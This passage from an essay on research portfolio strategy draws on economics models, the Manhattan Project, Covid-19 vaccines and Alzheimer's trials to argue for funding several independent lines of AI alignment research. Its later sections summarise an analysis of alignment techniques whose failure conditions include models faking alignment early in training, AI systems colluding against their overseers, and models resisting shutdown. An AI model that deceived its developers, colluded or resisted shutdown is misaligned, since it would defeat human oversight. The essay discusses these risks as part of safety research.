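
### What a hard deadline changes

Nelson assumed that every month of delay costs the same amount. Scherer objected that the cost of a delay is the benefits lost in the meantime, which can vary from month to month. A fighter aircraft provides benefits for years, so a short delay loses a small part of them. When a project has a hard deadline, finishing a month late loses the whole benefit.

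The average time to completion is then a poor guide. What matters is the chance of finishing by the deadline, which the aircraft figures give directly:

| Plan | Average cost | Average time | Finished by month 45 | By month 65 | By month 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One prototype | $90.0 million | 58.0 months | 40% | 40% | 100% |
| Two at once | $88.0 million | 50.8 months | 64% | 64% | 100% |
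| Three at once | $90.8 million | 46.5 months | 78% | 78% | 100% |
| Up to three in sequence | $80.4 million | 65.7 months | 40% | 64% | 64% |
| Three at once, then three more if all are poor | $88.8 million | 45.7 months | 78% | 95% | 95% |

With a deadline at month 45, building prototypes one after another is no better than building a single prototype. If the first design is poor, the Air Force learns this in month 20 and can't have a second design ready before month 60. Building three prototypes at once nearly doubles the chance of success. No plan can meet a deadline before month 40.

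The deadline also determines when to drop a design. Suppose the only prototype turns out poor. If the deadline is month 75, the Air Force should finish it anyway, because it will certainly be ready in month 70 and a new prototype might not succeed in time. If the deadline is month 65, the poor design can't be ready in time, so the Air Force should drop it immediately and try another. A funder who is unsure of the deadline will therefore often be unsure whether to drop a line of research.

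In Scherer's larger calculation, a one-year deadline cuts the four-year plan's chance of success from 93% to 48%, because only its first 66 trials count. Running 108 trials in that year instead raises the chance to 66%.

How many lines to start depends on how much an on-time success is worth. If the Air Force has a deadline at month 45 and abandons any design that cannot meet it, a third prototype is worth building when success is worth more than $119 million, and a tenth when success is worth more than $2.5 billion. Preventing a catastrophe would be worth far more than that, so on this reasoning a funder of alignment research should keep adding independent lines until money or capable people run out.

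### Scientists who choose for themselves

When researchers can choose what to work on, a choice that is sensible for each of them can be bad for the field. Kitcher (1990), in *The Division of Cognitive Labor*, tells a story about chemists who want to find the structure of an important molecule. They all use the more promising of two methods, but it is the wrong one for this molecule, and they never find the structure.

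Kitcher modelled the problem by giving each method a maximum chance of success, which it approaches as more people work on it. If n people use a method whose maximum is p, its chance of success is p × (1 − e^(−kn)), where k measures how quickly the method responds to extra people. Kitcher simplified by supposing that the two methods never both succeed, so their chances add up. With N people in total, the best number to put on the better method is

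(kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

where p₁ and p₂ are the two maxima and ln is the natural logarithm.

Suppose a hundred chemists can use either of two methods, whose maximum chances of success are 60% and 30%, and k = 0.1, so the first ten people on a method realise about 63% of its potential. If everyone uses the better method, the chance of success is 60%. The best division puts 53 or 54 people on it and the rest on the other, for a chance of 89%. But if there are fewer than seven chemists, all of them should use the better method, because each still adds more there than on the other.

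Kitcher argued that the chemists will divide between the methods without being told to if they want to win a prize for the discovery. Each person's chance of winning is the method's chance of success divided by the number of people using it, so a method becomes less attractive as more people use it. In the example, 68 prize-seekers settle on the better method and 32 on the other, which gives them an overall chance of success of 88.7%, very close to the best possible. If each chemist instead chose the method most likely to work, the overall chance would be 60%.

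The prize works less well when a method needs a critical mass of researchers. Suppose each method needs 30 people to reach its full potential and the first few add very little. If all 100 chemists work on the better method, each has a 0.6% chance of the prize, and one who switches alone would have about 0.1%. Eight who switch together would have 0.66% each, and others would then gain by joining them. Kitcher's remedy was to let laboratory directors move their whole group at once. A funder who pays for a complete new team can have the same effect.

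Strevens, in *The Role of the Priority Rule in Science* (2003), used this kind of reasoning to explain why science gives nearly all the credit to whoever makes a discovery first. A second team that makes the same discovery adds little for society, even if it finishes just behind the first. Strevens argued that rewarding only the winner allocates people among research programmes especially well. It still draws some scientists to programmes that are less likely to succeed, but it draws more to the programme with the higher potential than a scheme that rewards each scientist for what they add to a programme's chance of success.

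Rewarding only the winner can also lead researchers to choose projects that are too similar. Dasgupta and Maskin (1987), in *The Simple Economics of Research Portfolios*, modelled two teams competing for a prize equal to the full social value of their discovery. A team that moves to a less similar project raises the chance that one team succeeds where the other fails. Society benefits from this, but some of the benefit goes to the rival, so neither team moves far enough.

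Suppose one team pursues an approach with a 40% chance of success. A second team can copy it, in which case both succeed or fail together and split any prize evenly, or try an independent approach with a 20% chance. Copying gives the second team an expected 20% of the prize, while the independent approach gives it 16%, allowing for an even split if both succeed. The second team therefore copies, even though the independent approach would raise the chance that at least one team succeeds from 40% to 52%.

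Soares saw alignment's research leaders each set off in a new direction rather than cluster around the same approaches. If those leaders care more about their own ideas than about winning a prize, the theory does not predict that they will cluster. The theory better fits researchers who join someone else's agenda to earn a living. A funder can help these researchers by paying for an approach that would not otherwise be worth their time.

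The prize-seekers in Kitcher's and Strevens's models also know much more than real scientists do. Muldoon and Weisberg (2011), in *Robustness and Idealization in Models of Cognitive Labor*, simulated 500 scientists choosing between an easier project and a harder one, with equal rewards. When the scientists could see what everyone else was working on, most correctly chose the harder project, which needed more people. When they could see only colleagues within about half the full distance, most chose the easier project, and at less than about 30% of the full distance, nobody worked on the harder one. Each scientist saw only some of the people already on the easier project and so overestimated what one more would add.

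This makes a central funder or a public list of projects useful, since either can show which projects people are already working on. Neither helps with Muldoon and Weisberg's other objection, that nobody knows how a project's chance of success depends on the number of people working on it. They doubted that such chances are facts about the project at all. Chemists who relied on phlogiston, a substance once thought to escape from burning things, had no chance of finding the real principles of chemistry, however reasonable their bet looked at the time. On this view, a 5% chance of solving alignment describes a funder's uncertainty, and two well-informed funders can give different figures. Funders can still compare bets, but they have no reason to expect the field to agree on how to divide researchers among projects.

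Deliberately seeking neglected approaches need not be optimal either, as Alexander, Himmelreich and Thompson (2015) concluded in *Epistemic landscapes, optimal search and the division of cognitive labor*. They found errors in Weisberg and Muldoon's argument, based on a separate model, for the value of scientists who seek such approaches. Krakovna's test for a new line of alignment research avoids part of this problem because it requires an assumption that is both neglected and reasonable.

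### Keeping an unlucky idea alive

A field that starts with several lines of research may still drop a good one after a few bad results. Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), showed how sharing every result can make this mistake more likely.

Zollman began with four medical researchers choosing between a familiar treatment and a new one that is in fact better. They put the probability that the new one is better at 0.33, 0.49, 0.51 and 0.66. Each works on the treatment they think best, so only the last two test the new one. By bad luck, both get a discouraging result, which had a 40% chance of occurring if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse. Each such result multiplies the odds in favour of the new treatment by two thirds. After all four researchers see both results, their probabilities fall to 0.18, 0.30, 0.32 and 0.46. They now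 all prefer the old treatment, and because working on it gives them no evidence about the new one, they never find out that they were wrong.

This has a 16% chance of happening. If the most optimistic researcher had seen only their own result, their probability would have fallen to about 0.56, and they would have run another test.

Zollman's computer simulation repeats this process in larger groups:

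1. Each scientist starts with a random probability that the new method is better.
2. Each uses the method they think is better and records how often it succeeds. In the standard version, the old method succeeds 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each scientist makes 1,000 trials per round.
3. Each scientist updates their probability using their own results and those of the colleagues they are connected to.
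4. The rounds continue until everyone has gone back to the old method, or everyone is more than 99.99% sure that the new one is better.

Zollman ran this simulation 10,000 times for each of several patterns of communication. Groups in which everyone saw all the results reached the truth faster, but they were more likely to abandon the better method. Groups arranged in a circle, where each scientist saw only two neighbours' results, were slower but more reliable. A run of unlucky results misled a few neighbours at most, so somebody usually kept testing the new method long enough for its advantage to appear.

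When the methods are this close, a batch of 1,000 trials is weak evidence of which is better. Although the new method is better, about 46% of batches contain fewer than 500 successes and so wrongly suggest that it is worse.

*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the simulations with a wider range of settings and found that limited communication helps only when the problem is hard, because the group is small, each batch of data is small, or the two methods are nearly equal. Often more than one of these has to hold. With ten scientists and 1,000 trials each, the benefit was under two percentage points when the new method succeeded 51% of the time, and it disappeared at 52.5%, where only about 5% of batches make the new method look worse than the old one.

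Limiting communication can also make agreement much slower. Rosenstock and colleagues modeled groups of 100 scientists choosing between nearly equal methods. When everyone shared results with everyone else, the group agreed on the better method 99.12% of the time and took 20 rounds on average. When scientists shared only with their neighbors in a circle, the group agreed on the better method every time but took 1,977 rounds on average. If a round took a week, that would be about 38 years instead of five months.

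Alignment research is plausibly one of the hard cases, since the field is small and its evidence is weak. With a near deadline, though, it would have little time for the delay. Rosenstock and colleagues suggest that a better remedy is to have some scientists keep investigating both theories even when one looks worse. Giving scientists stronger initial beliefs, which took longer to change, also protected good ideas in a later version of Zollman's model, from 2010. In related simulations by Erich Kummerfeld and Zollman, when scientists often tried the method they thought worse, groups that shared everything did better than groups arranged in a circle.

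A funder can do much the same by committing money to a line of research for a fixed period, so that one discouraging result does not end it, while asking every team to publish all its results. Researchers can then pursue several ideas at once without anyone being kept uninformed. But if the commitment is too long, people stay on a poor line when they could be working on something else.

These simulations also cover only one new method competing with one familiar method, whereas a funder has to choose among many lines. Rosenstock and colleagues caution that nobody knows which real scientific communities resemble the simulations.

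### What alignment may lack

Nelson's Air Force saves money and time because each prototype shows whether its design is good. If the flights revealed nothing, the Air Force would have to pick one of the three prototypes at random, and it would again spend $110 million and 58 months. *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts* therefore recommends parallel work when the early stages can greatly reduce uncertainty.

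Developers of military equipment could often tell partway through a project how it would turn out. Klein (1962), in *The Decision Making Problem in Development*, drew on about fifty case studies, mostly of military projects. Testing an early model of a jet engine cost $5–15 million, while serious problems could still appear after $150 million had been spent. But by the time developers had spent a third to a half of the total, they could usually tell which engines would be good. Across eight missile programmes, estimates of the completion date mostly improved steadily as work went on. In one programme they got worse at first and did not improve much until late.

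Klein also described the case in which a developer can learn nothing without paying for the whole project. The developer's best option is then to choose using the first estimates, however uncertain. Klein thought that such projects were rare and that developers keen to learn early usually found a way to do so.

Alignment may be closer to that rare case, because a method can pass tests on today's models and still fail on a much more capable one. Kitcher avoided this difficulty by assuming that everyone can recognise a correct answer, and the scientists in Zollman's model can see whether each trial succeeded. Funding more lines still raises the chance that one of them is good, but without clear results a funder has little basis for deciding which to drop.

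Another advantage of Nelson's aircraft is that even the poor designs eventually fly, though they cost more and take longer. A line of alignment research built on a false assumption may never work, so funders may have no slow but reliable option to fall back on.

The harm from delay is also uncertain. A funder who knew the deadline could simply compare the plans by their chance of finishing in time, as in the table, but one with only a forecast has to average that chance over possible deadlines. Suppose the deadline is five years away on average and, if it hasn't already arrived, has the same chance of arriving each month. Building three prototypes at once then has a 47% chance of producing a finished aircraft in time, compared with 37% for the three-step sequence. More prototypes could not raise the chance above 51%, because even a good design takes 40 months.

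If the average deadline is 14 years instead, pursuing three approaches at once has a 76% chance of success, compared with 68% for pursuing them in sequence. If it is one year, the chances are 2.9% and 1.6%. The proportional advantage of working in parallel grows as the expected deadline gets shorter, but when the expected deadline is very short, most of the chance of success comes from cases where the deadline arrives later than expected.

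## Past programmes that ran several approaches at once

The atomic bomb was the main real example when Nelson made the case for parallel development in 1959, and writers on research policy have returned to it ever since. The American Covid-19 vaccine programme is a more recent success, while the long search for an Alzheimer's drug has gone much worse. Running several approaches at once can produce the first success sooner, or it can protect against a dead end without saving any time. The three cases differ in how much they gained of each benefit.

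### Fissile material for the atomic bomb

The Manhattan Project, the wartime programme to build an atomic bomb, needed a material that could sustain a chain reaction, and it had two candidates. Uranium 235 makes up only 0.72% of natural uranium and is very hard to separate. Plutonium is easier to separate chemically, but it has to be made in a nuclear reactor, and in 1942 physicists knew almost nothing about it.

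Scherer reports that in May 1942 the project's leaders were backing five methods of producing uranium 235 or plutonium, and expected each to cost about $100 million. The methods included gaseous diffusion, electromagnetic separation and the centrifuge, which all separate uranium 235.

James Conant, one of those leaders, wanted to keep all five. In a letter quoted in Lenfle (2011), *The strategy of parallel approaches in projects with unforeseeable uncertainty*, Conant wrote that the methods looked equally promising, but that unforeseen delays could make one six months or a year slower than another. Anyone who dropped two or three might keep the slow ones without knowing it.

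Suppose each method's delay is equally likely to be anything from zero to twelve months. On average, a single method then finishes six months late, the first of two finishes four months late, and the first of five finishes two months late. On those assumptions, running five methods instead of one saves four months and costs an extra $400 million.

The leaders of the American atomic bomb project would probably have chosen badly if they had backed only one method. In December 1941 the favourites were gaseous diffusion and the centrifuge. The centrifuge then proved intractable, and in November 1942 the leaders cancelled its production plant. Scherer notes that the ranking of the methods changed several times between 1940 and 1943. The centrifuge later became the preferred method of poorer countries that wanted to enrich uranium. It was a good idea, but dropping it may well have been right for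 a project that needed a bomb within about three years.

Scherer counts four methods that reached production. Lenfle reports that electromagnetic separation, gaseous diffusion, plutonium reactors and thermal diffusion were producing material by 1945, and that the leaders had discarded thermal diffusion at the start as less promising.

The Manhattan Project returned to thermal diffusion because, by the spring of 1944, no method was enriching uranium enough and the project had missed all its original delivery dates. In June, Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, suggested using thermal diffusion only to enrich uranium slightly and feeding the product into the other plants. The engineers had 90 days to build 21 copies of the Navy's small experimental plant. By April 1945, uranium was passing through thermal diffusion, then gaseous diffusion, then electromagnetic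 separation. Lenfle thinks combining the methods very probably saved the uranium route.

The numbered argument for many bets assumes that one complete success is enough. In this case, three methods that had each fallen short succeeded in combination. They could be combined because all three plants produced uranium, at different levels of enrichment. Lines of alignment research that start from conflicting assumptions may produce no results that the others can use.

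Los Alamos also worked on several bomb designs at once. Its first choice was a gun that fires one piece of fissile material into another. A small group worked on implosion, in which explosives crush a ball of plutonium, and an even smaller group worked on a fusion bomb that nobody expected to finish during the war.

In April 1944 Los Alamos received its first reactor-made plutonium. Its atoms split spontaneously five times as often as those in earlier samples, so the chain reaction in a gun-type bomb would begin too early and the bomb would fizzle. By July the laboratory's leaders accepted that a plutonium gun would never work. They then had no working bomb design for plutonium and too little uranium for a gun-type bomb.

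Oppenheimer moved most of the laboratory onto implosion within two weeks. But the new measurements that led him to drop the plutonium gun might have been misread, so for the next month the laboratory was to keep the people and equipment it would need to restart that work without losing more than another month. Few funders plan for the possibility that a cancellation was a mistake, and this precaution would cost little to copy.

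The implosion bomb exploded in a test on 16 July 1945, a year after the crisis. A uranium gun-type bomb destroyed Hiroshima on 6 August, and an implosion bomb destroyed Nagasaki three days later.

The Manhattan Project's first bombs of each type exploded only three weeks apart, so keeping both routes going to the end probably brought the first bomb forward by very little. It might even have slowed each route by dividing the staff. But it was valuable insurance, because in July 1944 either route could still have failed altogether. The small implosion group mattered most, because by the time the plutonium gun failed, the group had already done a year of work that extra people could not have done quickly.

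The project also saved time by overlapping steps that are normally done in sequence. In 1942 its leaders decided to skip the pilot stage and go directly from research to full-scale production. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, had plants designed and built from what he called "the most meager laboratory data". Engineers at DuPont, the chemical company that built the plutonium plant, designed it before the science it depended on was finished. This kind of overlap shortens serial time directly, but it means paying for things that may turn out to be wrong. The project could afford that because the government gave it almost unlimited resources.

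### Covid-19 vaccines

President Trump announced Operation Warp Speed, the US programme to speed up Covid-19 vaccines, on 15 May 2020. Moncef Slaoui, its scientific head, and Matthew Hepburn later explained its strategy in the *New England Journal of Medicine*, and gutsandgrowth's *Operation Warp Speed Strategy* reproduces the main passages. They planned for eight vaccines, two on each of four technologies, and had announced six:

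| Technology | How it works | Candidates |
|---|---|---|
| mRNA | Gives cells genetic instructions for making a viral protein | Moderna; Pfizer and BioNTech |
| Viral vector | Uses a harmless virus to carry the instructions | AstraZeneca; Janssen (Johnson & Johnson) |
| Protein | Injects the protein itself, with an ingredient that strengthens the immune response | Novavax; Sanofi and GSK |

Spreading vaccines across several technologies raises the chance that at least one succeeds. Suppose each technology has a 50% chance of failing outright, and if it works, each vaccine that uses it has a 50% chance of success. Each vaccine then has a 25% chance overall. Eight vaccines on one technology have just under a 50% chance of at least one success, while two on each of four technologies have an 85% chance. Four vaccines, one on each technology, have a 68% chance. A second vaccine on each technology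 therefore still helps, but much less than a first vaccine on a new one.

The portfolio was less varied than its number of technologies suggests, because all six announced vaccines targeted the same part of the virus, its spike protein. If immunity to the spike had not protected people, all six would probably have failed, regardless of delivery method.

The six companies each received between $1.2 billion (AstraZeneca) and $2.48 billion (Moderna), according to ANCOR's *Covid-19 Vaccine Trials* (2022). The total was about $10.9 billion, and some of the contracts paid only for doses. Much of the money bought doses before anyone knew whether the vaccine worked, so companies could make hundreds of millions of doses that might have to be thrown away, as 1619 Education explains.

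The programme did not need to choose a winner early. Each vaccine went into its own large trial, in which a monitoring board compared infections in the vaccine and placebo groups. Regulators had said in advance that a vaccine should be at least 50% effective. The trials produced results within months, and these were hard to dispute because early figures put the Pfizer and Moderna vaccines above 90%.

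Regulators authorised both vaccines in December 2020, seven months after the programme began. Critics had objected at the start that no vaccine against a new pathogen had ever gone from discovery to approval in under four years. But BioCentury also reports that Slaoui had predicted a few hundred million doses by the end of 2020, about ten times the actual number.

The first two vaccines both used mRNA, so a government that had backed a single mRNA vaccine would have had one in the same month. A government that had backed only protein vaccines might have waited until July 2022, when US regulators authorised Novavax's, although Novavax might have moved faster if it had received all the money and attention. Funding both types therefore saved up to 19 months, depending on which type the government would otherwise have backed. Conant had hoped for this benefit in 1942, and it is much clearer here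 than in the bomb project.

Running several vaccine candidates at once accounts for only part of the speed. Most of the gain over the usual four years or more must have come from steps that every candidate could take, above all manufacturing during the trials instead of after them. In Simunaci's *Road to COVID-19 vaccine is fast, safe*, Slaoui describes working out which parts of vaccine development the programme could speed up and which it should leave alone. More money can shorten a trial by recruiting more volunteers, so that infections accumulate sooner, but it can't shorten the weeks between doses or the wait for side effects.

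The eight vaccines were also meant to increase supply, a purpose that alignment research mostly lacks. Slaoui and Hepburn wanted 300 million doses in the first half of 2021, and a second or third successful vaccine would have helped to reach that number.

### Alzheimer's drugs

Companies searching for an Alzheimer's drug each chose their own targets, with nobody planning the search as a portfolio, and many relied on the amyloid hypothesis, which John Hardy and Gerald Higgins set out in 1992. According to the hypothesis, the disease begins when protein fragments called amyloid beta build up in the brain, and this buildup leads to the other damage, including tangles of another protein, tau, and the death of brain cells.

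Guth (2026), in *The highest clinical trial failure rate for any disease in modern medicine*, collected 567 mid-stage and late-stage Alzheimer's trials that ended between 2010 and May 2026, and classified 497 of them by how the drug was meant to work. Amyloid was the target in 153, or 31%, and tau in 23. Amyloid's share of patients and money was much larger than its share of trials. Eleven of the 12 largest trials targeted it, and companies stopped ten of the 12 because the drug was not working.

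The drugs were clustered in the same way. Among the targets that companies were already testing and that had the strongest evidence of a link to the disease, *Beyond the streetlight* reports 36 drugs aimed at the protein that amyloid comes from, 17 at tau, and between one and four at each of the others.

Guth blames institutions. Regulators had accepted amyloid removal as grounds for early approval, so a company with an amyloid drug knew what it had to show. Researchers who had built careers on amyloid sat on grant panels. An executive who cancelled an expensive programme faced more trouble than one who let it run and fail. Dennis Selkoe, a leading defender of the hypothesis, replies that researchers converged on amyloid because the evidence was good, including inherited mutations in the amyloid gene that cause the disease. These accounts could both be true, since each company may have made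 a defensible bet even if too many companies made the same one.

In a study published in 2014, Andrew Lo, an economist at MIT, and three co-authors described a hypothetical fund that would start a portfolio of 64 Alzheimer's drug projects at once. Each project would cost $600 million and take 13 years, for a total of $38.4 billion. MIT News compares that total with the $150 billion that Medicare and Medicaid were expected to spend on Alzheimer's patients in 2014 alone. An earlier draft, *Parallel Discovery of Alzheimer Therapeutics* (Lo, Ho and colleagues, 2013), describes the method.

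The simulation works as follows:

1. Two of the authors who knew the science estimated each project's chance of success, from 1% to 15%.
2. They also judged how closely the fortunes of every pair of projects were linked, and turned "low", "moderate", "medium" and "high" into correlations of 10%, 25%, 50% and 90%.
3. A computer draws a random score for each project from a bell curve, so that the scores of linked projects tend to be high or low together.
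4. A project succeeds if its score passes a threshold, which is set so that the project succeeds as often as step 1 requires.
5. The computer repeats this many times and records how often at least one project succeeds.

If 64 independent projects each have a 5% chance of success, at least one succeeds 96% of the time. Lo's team reported that this falls to 90% when every pair has a correlation of 10%, to 69% at 40% and to 40% at 80%. At 80%, the 64 projects are as likely to produce a success as about ten independent ones. An exact calculation using the draft's method gives about 87%, 59% and 26%, so the true penalty for correlation may be larger than reported. At 80% correlation, tripling each project's chance to 15% raises the reported figure from 40% to 62%, while cutting the correlation to 10% instead raises it to 90%.

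With the experts' own estimates, the chance of at least one success was 87%. The midpoints of the ranges they gave would put it at about 97% if the projects were independent. Amyloid accounts for 26 of the 64 projects, including the 12 with the best odds, and for about two thirds of the expected successes. If every amyloid project failed, the other 38 would still have about a 69% chance of at least one success, assuming they were independent of one another.

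Lo and colleagues describe these correlations as conjectured, since there were too few successful Alzheimer's drugs to estimate them from data. In their analysis, the fund would have lost private investors about 14% a year on average, but over 30 years it could have repaid a government through lower spending on care.

In the model, a company that tries one drug at a time, with a 5% chance of success and 13 years for each, waits 260 years on average for its first success. Running 64 at once gives a good chance of a success in year 13, but running more can't produce one sooner because each drug still takes 13 years.

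Nobody set up the fund. In the decade after the study appeared, two amyloid antibodies, lecanemab and donanemab, slowed patients' decline in late-stage trials and won US approval, according to *Key considerations for combination therapy in Alzheimer's clinical trials*. Lo's experts had given amyloid antibodies the best odds of success. A funder who had avoided amyloid because the field was crowded would have missed both drugs.

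The benefit of the antibodies is disputed. Cochrane's *Are medicines (anti-amyloid monoclonal antibodies) that reduce the build-up of abnormal proteins*, published in April 2026, pooled 17 trials with 20,342 participants. The reviewers judged the effect on thinking and dementia severity to be trivial after 18 months. They found that 119 in 1,000 treated patients developed brain swelling, compared with 12 in 1,000 on placebo. Critics quickly pointed out that 15 of the 17 trials tested drugs that had failed or been withdrawn (Applied Clinical Trials, 2026).

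That objection matters for a portfolio because a funder who makes many bets expects most of them to fail and needs to know how good the best one is, which an average tends to hide. The pooled result is better evidence about the shared idea, since it suggests that removing amyloid does not reliably help. The trial of a newer antibody, sabirnetug, also suggests this. *Sabirnetug Misses Primary Endpoint in Phase 2 Alzheimer Disease Trial* (Walters, 2026) reports that the drug lowered amyloid but did not slow decline in its mid-stage trial, and that its developer stopped work on it in October 2026.

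Diranersen, a drug that targets tau rather than amyloid, has also shown promise. In a mid-stage trial, its best dose slowed decline by 38% over 96 weeks, or by 1.09 points on an 18-point scale, according to Volpe (2026), in *New Alzheimer's drug slows cognitive decline*. Larger trials have yet to confirm the result, and nobody has explained why higher doses did no better. Bell (2026) had already raised that question in July, in *Biogen data highlight promise, questions surrounding tau-targeting Alzheimer's drugs*.

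Most other alternative approaches to treating Alzheimer's have failed. Guth lists five failures since 2022, each with a different target, including a diabetes drug that two trials tested on 3,808 people. Guth takes this as a sign of a deeper problem than the choice of target. Five failures are weak evidence for that, since five independent drugs with a 5% chance of success each would all fail 77% of the time. The timing of the trials is stronger evidence. In families with inherited Alzheimer's, brain changes begin 15 to 25 years before symptoms, yet most trials enrol people who already have symptoms and follow them for 18 to 24 months. If that is too late for treatment to work, most of these drugs would fail for the same reason, whatever they target.

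Diversifying by target would not have protected a funder against that mistake. The funder would also have had to pay for trials in people who were still healthy, which take many years because the disease develops slowly. Hundreds of parallel trials did little to shorten this serial time. Lecanemab won full approval in 2023, 31 years after Hardy and Higgins published their hypothesis. The variety of targets did provide some protection, which will have proved useful if diranersen's result holds up.

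### How far these histories apply

Famous examples of parallel research are mostly successes. Scherer's examples include Thomas Edison, who is said to have tried 1,600 materials for a light-bulb filament, and DuPont, which made 81 compounds on the way to nylon and took five of them further. Programmes that tried several approaches and failed are less likely to be written about. Scherer concedes that there is no systematic evidence of how widely organisations use parallel approaches, so how often they work is also unknown.

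These programmes also lack a comparison group. The United States did not run a second Manhattan Project with a single method, and some companies would no doubt have produced Covid-19 vaccines without the government's programme, as Vanity Fair (2023) acknowledges. Both programmes combined money, urgency and parallel approaches, so it is easy to credit the variety of approaches with gains that came from the budget, or from companies' willingness to build factories early.

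The bomb and vaccine programmes also began after much of the slow scientific work was done. Physicists had published the main facts about fission before the Manhattan Project began, and its official historian, Henry DeWolf Smyth, wrote that they had already identified several possible routes to a chain reaction. They therefore knew in principle what a solution would involve. Alzheimer's researchers started many trials without a settled account of what causes the disease, and alignment looks more like Alzheimer's research than the bomb programme in that respect.

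Finally, each programme could find out whether its approaches worked. A bomb either explodes or fizzles, and researchers running a vaccine trial can count infections. Results are less clear for Alzheimer's drugs, because decline is slow and patients differ, but a trial can still compare treated patients with untreated ones. But companies relied for years on a quicker measure, the amount of amyloid in the brain, that poorly predicted whether patients would benefit. Alignment researchers have no safe trial of that kind to check their own quick measures against.

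## Whether alignment approaches fail for the same reasons

Most Alzheimer's trials enrolled people who already had symptoms, and that one choice may have caused trials of many different drugs to fail. Alignment researchers could be making a similar mistake. If most of their approaches depend on the same assumption about how AI systems learn, funding many of them gives less protection than funding the same number of independent approaches.

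### Seven techniques and seven conditions

Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, made the most direct attempt to check. They took seven techniques for making an AI safe and asked which of seven conditions could make each one fail. The techniques are:

- *Human feedback* trains a model to give answers that people rate highly.
- *AI feedback* replaces some or all of the human raters with an AI that follows written principles.
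- *Weak-to-strong training* uses a weaker supervisor's imperfect answers to train a stronger model, in the hope that the stronger model will outdo its supervisor.
- *Debate* has two AIs argue opposite sides of a question before a human judge, on the assumption that the truth is easier to defend.
- *Representation engineering* finds patterns of activity inside a model that correspond to concepts such as honesty, then strengthens or suppresses them.
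- *Scientist AI* is a proposed system that explains observations and answers questions but has no goals of its own.
- *Iterated amplification* has a person split a hard task into pieces for weaker AIs, trains a stronger AI on the combined result, and repeats.

The conditions are:

- *High cost*: making the AI safe costs so much, usually in performance, that developers will not do it.
- *Capability jump*: AI becomes extremely capable, or improves very suddenly.
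- *Early deception*: models start pretending to share their developers' goals early in training.
- *Collusion*: AI systems that should check one another cooperate against the people in charge.
- *Emergent misalignment*: training on one narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model misbehave broadly.
- *Hard evaluation*: judging an answer is not much easier than producing it.
- *Unsafe generalisation*: a model that behaves well in training behaves dangerously in new situations.

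"Prone" in the table means that Dung and Mai see a non-negligible chance of failure when the condition holds. The conference version they published in July 2026 has the same entries.

| Technique | High cost | Capability jump | Early deception | Collusion | Emergent misalignment | Hard evaluation | Unsafe generalisation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human feedback | – | Prone | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone |
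| AI feedback | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Weak-to-strong training | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Debate | Unclear | Prone | – | Prone | Prone | Prone | Prone |
| Representation engineering | – | – | Prone | – | – | – | Prone |
| Scientist AI | Prone | Unclear | – | Unclear | – | – | – |
| Iterated amplification | Prone | – | – | – | – | – | Prone |

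Human feedback, AI feedback and weak-to-strong training share five failure conditions because all three are inexpensive additions to the way developers already build models. Developers train a model on a vast amount of text and then adjust its behaviour. If the model has already learned to deceive by the time the adjustment starts, for example, it can pretend to behave well under any of the three.

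Six of the seven techniques depend on training generalising safely. The exception is Scientist AI, which is meant to avoid building a system with goals that would need aligning.

The techniques that differ most from current practice also have the greatest practical drawbacks. Dung and Mai expect a Scientist AI to be substantially less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future. Iterated amplification needs a person to split up every task, and some tasks may be too difficult for anyone to split. A company that adopted either technique could fall behind its competitors, so Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects are better placed to try them.

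In 16 of the 21 possible pairs of techniques, the table marks both techniques as prone to at least one of the same conditions. The other five pairs all include Scientist AI. Dung and Mai favour research on combining debate with representation engineering, because unsafe generalisation is the only weakness the two share. But they knew of no leading model trained with debate, and a developer using both techniques would have to pay for both.

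The table and the text disagree in places. The table lists iterated amplification as not prone to early deception or collusion, but according to the text, the AIs working on different pieces of a task may be prone to both. A capability jump is a failure condition for Scientist AI in the text, but the table marks this as unclear. In their discussion, Dung and Mai describe representation engineering as prone only to early deception, although in their analysis they identify unsafe generalisation as a key weakness.

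A simple model shows how much these details matter. It leaves out cost, gives each of the other six conditions an independent 20% chance of holding, and assumes that a condition that holds always defeats the techniques prone to it. It also assumes that a capability jump would defeat Scientist AI but collusion would not. The table below adds techniques one at a time.

| Techniques available | Chance that at least one works |
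|---|---|
| Human feedback | 33% |
| Add AI feedback and weak-to-strong training | 33% |
| Add representation engineering | 64% |
| Add debate | 71% |
| Add iterated amplification | 80% by the table, 71% by the text |
| Add Scientist AI | 96% by the table, 93% by the text |

AI feedback and weak-to-strong training add nothing here because they fail under every condition that makes human feedback fail. Iterated amplification adds either nine percentage points or nothing, depending on whether the table or the text is correct.

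The 20% is invented, and the entries are two researchers' judgements rather than measurements. The entries are also yes-or-no, so they don't distinguish remote possibilities from likely ones. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory and highly uncertain. It covers only a sample of techniques and conditions, and leaves out monitoring, safety testing and other ways of limiting the harm a misaligned AI can do. Those methods may well fail for different reasons.

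Researchers have measured shared failures among narrower safeguards. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) studied defences against users who try to trick a model into harmful answers. It found that shared failures mostly reflected how hard each case was, and did not show that the defences had a common flaw.

### Failing in use and failing to mature

Dung and Mai asked whether finished methods would fail together once developers relied on them. A research funder also needs to know whether several lines of research would all fail to produce a finished method before the deadline. Approaches can share one of these risks without sharing the other. Human feedback and AI feedback both succeeded as research and are widely used by developers, but they would fail under nearly the same conditions. Debate and representation engineering have mostly different weaknesses in use, but research on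 both could stall if, for example, researchers could not get access to the models they need.

A capability jump can defeat a method that worked on weaker systems, and it also leaves less time to finish every line of research still under way. A finished method may also go unused because it costs too much, and a funder who wants to prevent a catastrophe should count that as a failure.

Compatibility matters much more for finished methods than for research. Dung and Mai think developers can combine human feedback, AI feedback, weak-to-strong training and representation engineering fairly easily. But debate and iterated amplification assume that a model acquires its abilities and its alignment in the same process, and Scientist AI may need a new design. So, except for representation engineering, the techniques that are easiest to combine are also the ones whose reasons for failure overlap most.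 This limits developers who want several layers of protection, but a funder can support two incompatible lines of research and leave developers to use whichever works.

Dung and Mai similarly recommend keeping methods in reserve. If models built in the usual way began to resist shutdown, developers could switch to a training method that makes such resistance less likely. This only helps if researchers have finished that method by then and developers still have time to switch.

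### One success or several layers

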